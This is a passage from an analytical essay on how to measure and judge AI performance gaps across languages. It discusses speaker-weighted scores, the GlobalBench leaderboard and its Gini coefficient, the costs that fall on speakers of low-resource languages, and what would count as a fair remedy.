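| Exponent τ | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 0.4 | 70.0 | 79.8 |
| 1 | 70.0 | 87.1 |

The uneven model scores higher once the number of speakers has any weight, because the largest language is one of its best. At τ = 1, the 10 million speakers of language D have less than 1% of the weight, so a model that was useless to them would lose almost none of its score. The formula is a good way to state a value judgement precisely, but it can't determine which exponent is right.

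The last standard is a **minimum usable level for everyone**. Under this standard, each language must reach a level at which the model is good enough for a given purpose, and differences above that level don't count. If the minimum is 65, the even model is usable in all four languages and the uneven model in two. If the minimum is 75, the even model is usable in none, while the uneven model is still usable in A and B, whose speakers make up 91% of the total.

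A minimum score for every language is probably closest to what a user wants to know, since somebody who writes in language D gains nothing from hearing that the gap to English has narrowed from 60 points to 50. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and that choice can determine whether a model passes. With a minimum of 80% on Global-MMLU, Claude Opus 4.8 would pass in all 42 languages. At 85%, it would fail in at least Igbo and Yoruba. An exam score also doesn't measure usability. A model that is right 80% of the time may be good enough for suggesting recipes but dangerous for calculating a medicine dose.

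The worst-off rule and the speaker-weighted benefit have opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to publish both the lowest score and the speaker-weighted score. A developer that publishes a table of results by language can calculate both from it.

### GlobalBench

GlobalBench, which Song, Cui and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a public leaderboard built around these ideas. It can accept datasets and results for 17 language tasks in 6,671 languages. At the time of the paper, it had 966 datasets in 190 languages, but system results covered only six tasks and 62 languages.

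For each task, the leaderboard takes the best result that anyone has submitted in each language. It then reports the benefit with τ = 1 and with τ = 0. It also reports the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For *n* languages with scores *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, ordered from lowest to highest, the coefficient is:

*G* = (*n* + 1 − 2 × (*n* *y*₁ + (*n* − 1) *y*₂ + … + 1 × *y*ₙ) / (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ)) / *n*

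It is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when only one language out of many scores above 0. In the invented pair above, it is 0 for the even model and 0.16 for the uneven one.

The most important decision in GlobalBench was to give untested languages a score of zero. An ordinary benchmark average leaves them out, so adding a difficult language usually lowers the average, whereas adding a language to GlobalBench can only raise the overall benefit. The results below cover three of the tasks, including named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and question answering, in which systems copy their answer out of a passage.

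| Task | Benefit, every speaker equal | Benefit, every language equal | Gini coefficient | People whose first language has results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | 0.449 | 0.0067 | 0.992 | 59% |
| Question answering | 0.346 | 0.0020 | 0.998 | 44% |
| Text classification | 0.048 | 0.0001 | 1.000 | 5% |

The benefit of 0.0067 is low almost entirely because named-entity recognition had results in only 60 of the 6,671 languages. Across those 60 alone, average utility is about 0.75. Dividing the speaker-weighted figure of 0.449 by the share of people covered also gives about 0.75. So the systems did roughly as well in small tested languages as in large ones, and 0.0067 is far below 0.449 because most small languages had no results.

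The Gini coefficient has the same problem. Its actual value is 0.992, and it would still be 0.991 if all 60 tested languages had identical scores and the rest had zero. It therefore barely reflects inequality among the tested languages, which is what a tier table measures. Song, Cui and colleagues, who built the measure, may have misread it themselves. They conclude that named-entity recognition is the least equitable of the six tasks, but its coefficient is the lowest, which makes it the most equal.

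The leaderboard also lists the most under-served languages, using τ = 0.4. Song, Cui and colleagues say they chose this value largely by looking at the results and picking one that put both larger and smaller languages near the top. They rank each submission by how much it raises the τ-weighted benefit, so researchers can earn credit for building the first dataset for a language as well as for building a better system. This incentive is sensible because a new test in a neglected language is useful even if every system fails it.

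Treating "untested" as "zero" distorts the list. For machine translation, the three most under-served source languages were Mandarin, Spanish and Arabic. For question answering, Japanese, one of the seven Winners, was the second most under-served. Plenty of software could translate Mandarin in 2023, but nobody had submitted suitable results to GlobalBench. The list therefore shows where the leaderboard needs data, which is only sometimes where people need better software.

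A report could give a range rather than assume either that untested languages score zero or that they score like the tested ones. For named-entity recognition, the speaker-weighted benefit is 0.45 under the first assumption and 0.76 under the second. The second figure is surely too high, since testers tend to start with well-supported languages, but the width of the range shows how much the result depends on missing tests.

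The leaderboard counts only first-language speakers, a limitation that Song, Cui and colleagues acknowledge. This gives much less weight to languages spoken mainly as a second language. Naija, for example, would count as 8 million people instead of 121 million, which reduces its weight by a factor of about 15 at τ = 1 and about 3 at τ = 0.4. Datasets in different languages may also differ in difficulty, as the local exams in INCLUDE do.

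### From a lower score to unfair treatment

People often go straight from a tier table to the claim that AI treats speakers of low-resource languages unfairly. That may well be true, but the table alone doesn't establish it. The argument needs several premises:

- The model scores lower in the low-resource tier.
- The lower score reflects a real difference in what the model can do in the languages of that tier.
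- The speakers lose something that matters to them as a result.
- Somebody could reduce that loss at a reasonable cost.
- Whoever could do so has a duty to the speakers.

The first premise is a measurement, and the gap is too large to doubt in most models. The second is mostly right, since translation errors and chance can't explain gaps as large as those in many models. But the second premise can be true of a tier without being true of every language in it. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% in Nepali, half a point below its medium-tier average, so Nepali speakers have little reason to complain on this test, even though the average for their tier is four points lower.

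The opposite mistake, assuming that a language improved because its tier average rose, is more harmful because the average can hide a decline, as it did with Igbo in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Igbo speakers don't benefit from better answers in Sinhala. A claim about how well a model works for a group of speakers therefore has to start from the score in their own language, and the tier average is at most a reason to check the individual scores.

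### What speakers lose

It is harder to establish whether a lower score leaves people worse off, because they rarely want to ask benchmark questions. The most direct evidence concerns price. Developers that sell access to their models usually charge by the token, so a request that takes three times as many tokens in one language as in English costs three times as much. Peppin and colleagues reproduce measurements from 2023 in which ChatGPT needed many more tokens for the same content in non-Latin scripts. More tokens also mean a longer wait for the answer.

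This extra cost depends on the script and on how the developer built the vocabulary, so it doesn't closely follow the resource classes and can affect a class 5 language such as Japanese. Newer vocabularies have probably reduced it in many languages. A person who uses a free chatbot doesn't pay by the token, but a local company that builds a service on a model does.

Much less is known about how well models answer people's own questions. Cohere Labs Community's *Sinhala Is Not Just Low-Resource* argues that Sinhala is "under-evaluated" as well as short of data. It calls for tests of real Sinhala, including local context, everyday use and sentences that mix Sinhala with another language. Ranasinghe and colleagues have a new benchmark, which they describe as the first for language understanding in Sinhala. It leaves out mixed text because it is meant to test Sinhala in its own script.

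Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, which could fill this gap cheaply. Peppin and colleagues warn that these graders are probably less reliable in low-resource languages too. Answer quality may therefore be hard to measure for the speakers who get the worst answers.

Figures on AI use by country could in principle show whether poor performance discourages people from using it, but countries where people mainly speak low-resource languages are often poorer and have worse internet access. Lower use would point to language only after adjusting for those differences, and even then the cause might be something other than poor performance, such as a lack of products in people's languages.

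Safeguards against harmful output are also less reliable in low-resource languages, as Peppin and colleagues describe, so speakers of these languages can lose safety as well as convenience.

The usual objection is that many speakers of low-resource languages also know a larger one. A Yoruba speaker who reads English well can ask in English and get the better answer, and many people in India, Nigeria and Kenya switch languages depending on the task. This is a strong point, because it means the number of people who speak a language overstates the number who are harmed when a model performs poorly in it.

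People who know only a poorly supported language well can't easily switch to one that AI handles better. They are likely to have had less schooling, so they may have the most to gain from a program that explains things patiently. Even people who speak a second language may not know it well enough for what they need. For example, a farmer may know enough English to buy seed but not enough to describe what is wrong with a crop.

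If enough speakers switch to another language, their own may suffer. Joshi and colleagues suggest, but don't measure, that a lack of technology could lead native speakers of class 0 languages to move towards class 5 languages. It would be odd to call a language well served because its speakers have learned to use another one instead.

One could adapt the speaker-weighted formula to this objection by counting only people who have no good alternative language. That would favour large languages with many monolingual speakers and give almost no weight to the small local languages that Bird describes, whose speakers normally know others. Those communities might accept this or might see it as giving up on their languages, and the formula can't settle that question for them either.

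### Who could do better

Some of the gap is avoidable. Ranasinghe and colleagues, a university group, trained three Sinhala models, each on a single graphics card in about 18 days. They report that their models outperformed earlier Sinhala models and XLM-R, which a large company developed. The Sinhala models are small and built for tasks such as detecting offensive posts, and they can't hold a conversation.

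Other obstacles are outside any developer's control. When Cohere's Aya project was collecting examples in many languages, 35 volunteers began contributing in Burmese but withdrew after civil war broke out in Myanmar. In other countries, power cuts interrupted the project's online meetings. A developer can't reasonably be blamed for such events, although it could spend more money where volunteers can't work for free.

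Waiting may not close the gap between languages. Peppin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which developers use good models to generate training text for the next ones. This works best in languages where models are already good, so those languages could move further ahead. However, the strongest models' scores have been rising faster in low-tier languages than in English, so the gap on multiple-choice tests has so far narrowed despite this circle.

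Choudhury and Deshpande also consider a view on which it is acceptable for a model to do worse in a language because less training data is available, since the amount of data partly reflects the work people have put in. Gaps caused by a language's grammar or its distance from English are unacceptable on this view, because they are due to bad luck.

The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the amount of data also depends partly on luck. Ranathunga and de Silva found that the number of Wikipedia articles in a language correlates at 0.56 with its speakers' economic output and at 0.52 with the number of speakers. Neither correlation proves a cause, but a community with little money and unreliable electricity will have more difficulty writing an encyclopedia, however hard its members work.

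An organization's duty to act depends on what it has promised and how much people rely on it. A company that says it supports only eight languages, not including Igbo, has made no promise to Igbo speakers. But if it advertises its model as multilingual based on an average score across all languages, Igbo speakers have a fair complaint when the model fails them. A government that replaces a public office with a chatbot has the strongest duty, because its citizens can't get the service elsewhere.

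### What would count as a remedy

Even if the gap is unfair, closing it isn't always an improvement. A developer could equalise the scores of the uneven model above by reducing them all to 40. Speakers of A, B and C would be worse off, and speakers of D would gain nothing. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a decisive objection to making equal scores the only goal. The other three standards avoid this objection because the reduced model is not better than the original under any of them.

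Gaps between languages may still matter for their own sake where people compete. If two applicants for the same job or scholarship prepare with a model in different languages, the one who gets worse help is at a disadvantage, even if that help is better than last year's. Raising the scores for both languages by ten points leaves the disadvantage roughly unchanged. For someone who wants to understand a letter from the hospital, how well the model works in their own language matters much more than the gap.

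Some communities don't want outsiders to collect their language, so the remedy also can't simply be to collect as much text and speech as possible. They may consider certain stories or names private, or expect a company to profit from recordings they gave for another purpose. GlobalBench would keep scoring such a language zero, and would rank it as more under-served the more speakers it has. If the speakers have refused, that zero isn't evidence of unfair treatment, and a developer would treat them worse by copying their recordings to raise the score.

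A refusal applies only to what the community was asked about. Speakers who don't want a translation system may still want a spellchecker or a searchable dictionary. One group also can't refuse on behalf of another. A coverage table could mark a language as "declined" rather than "untested", but somebody would first have to ask its speakers.
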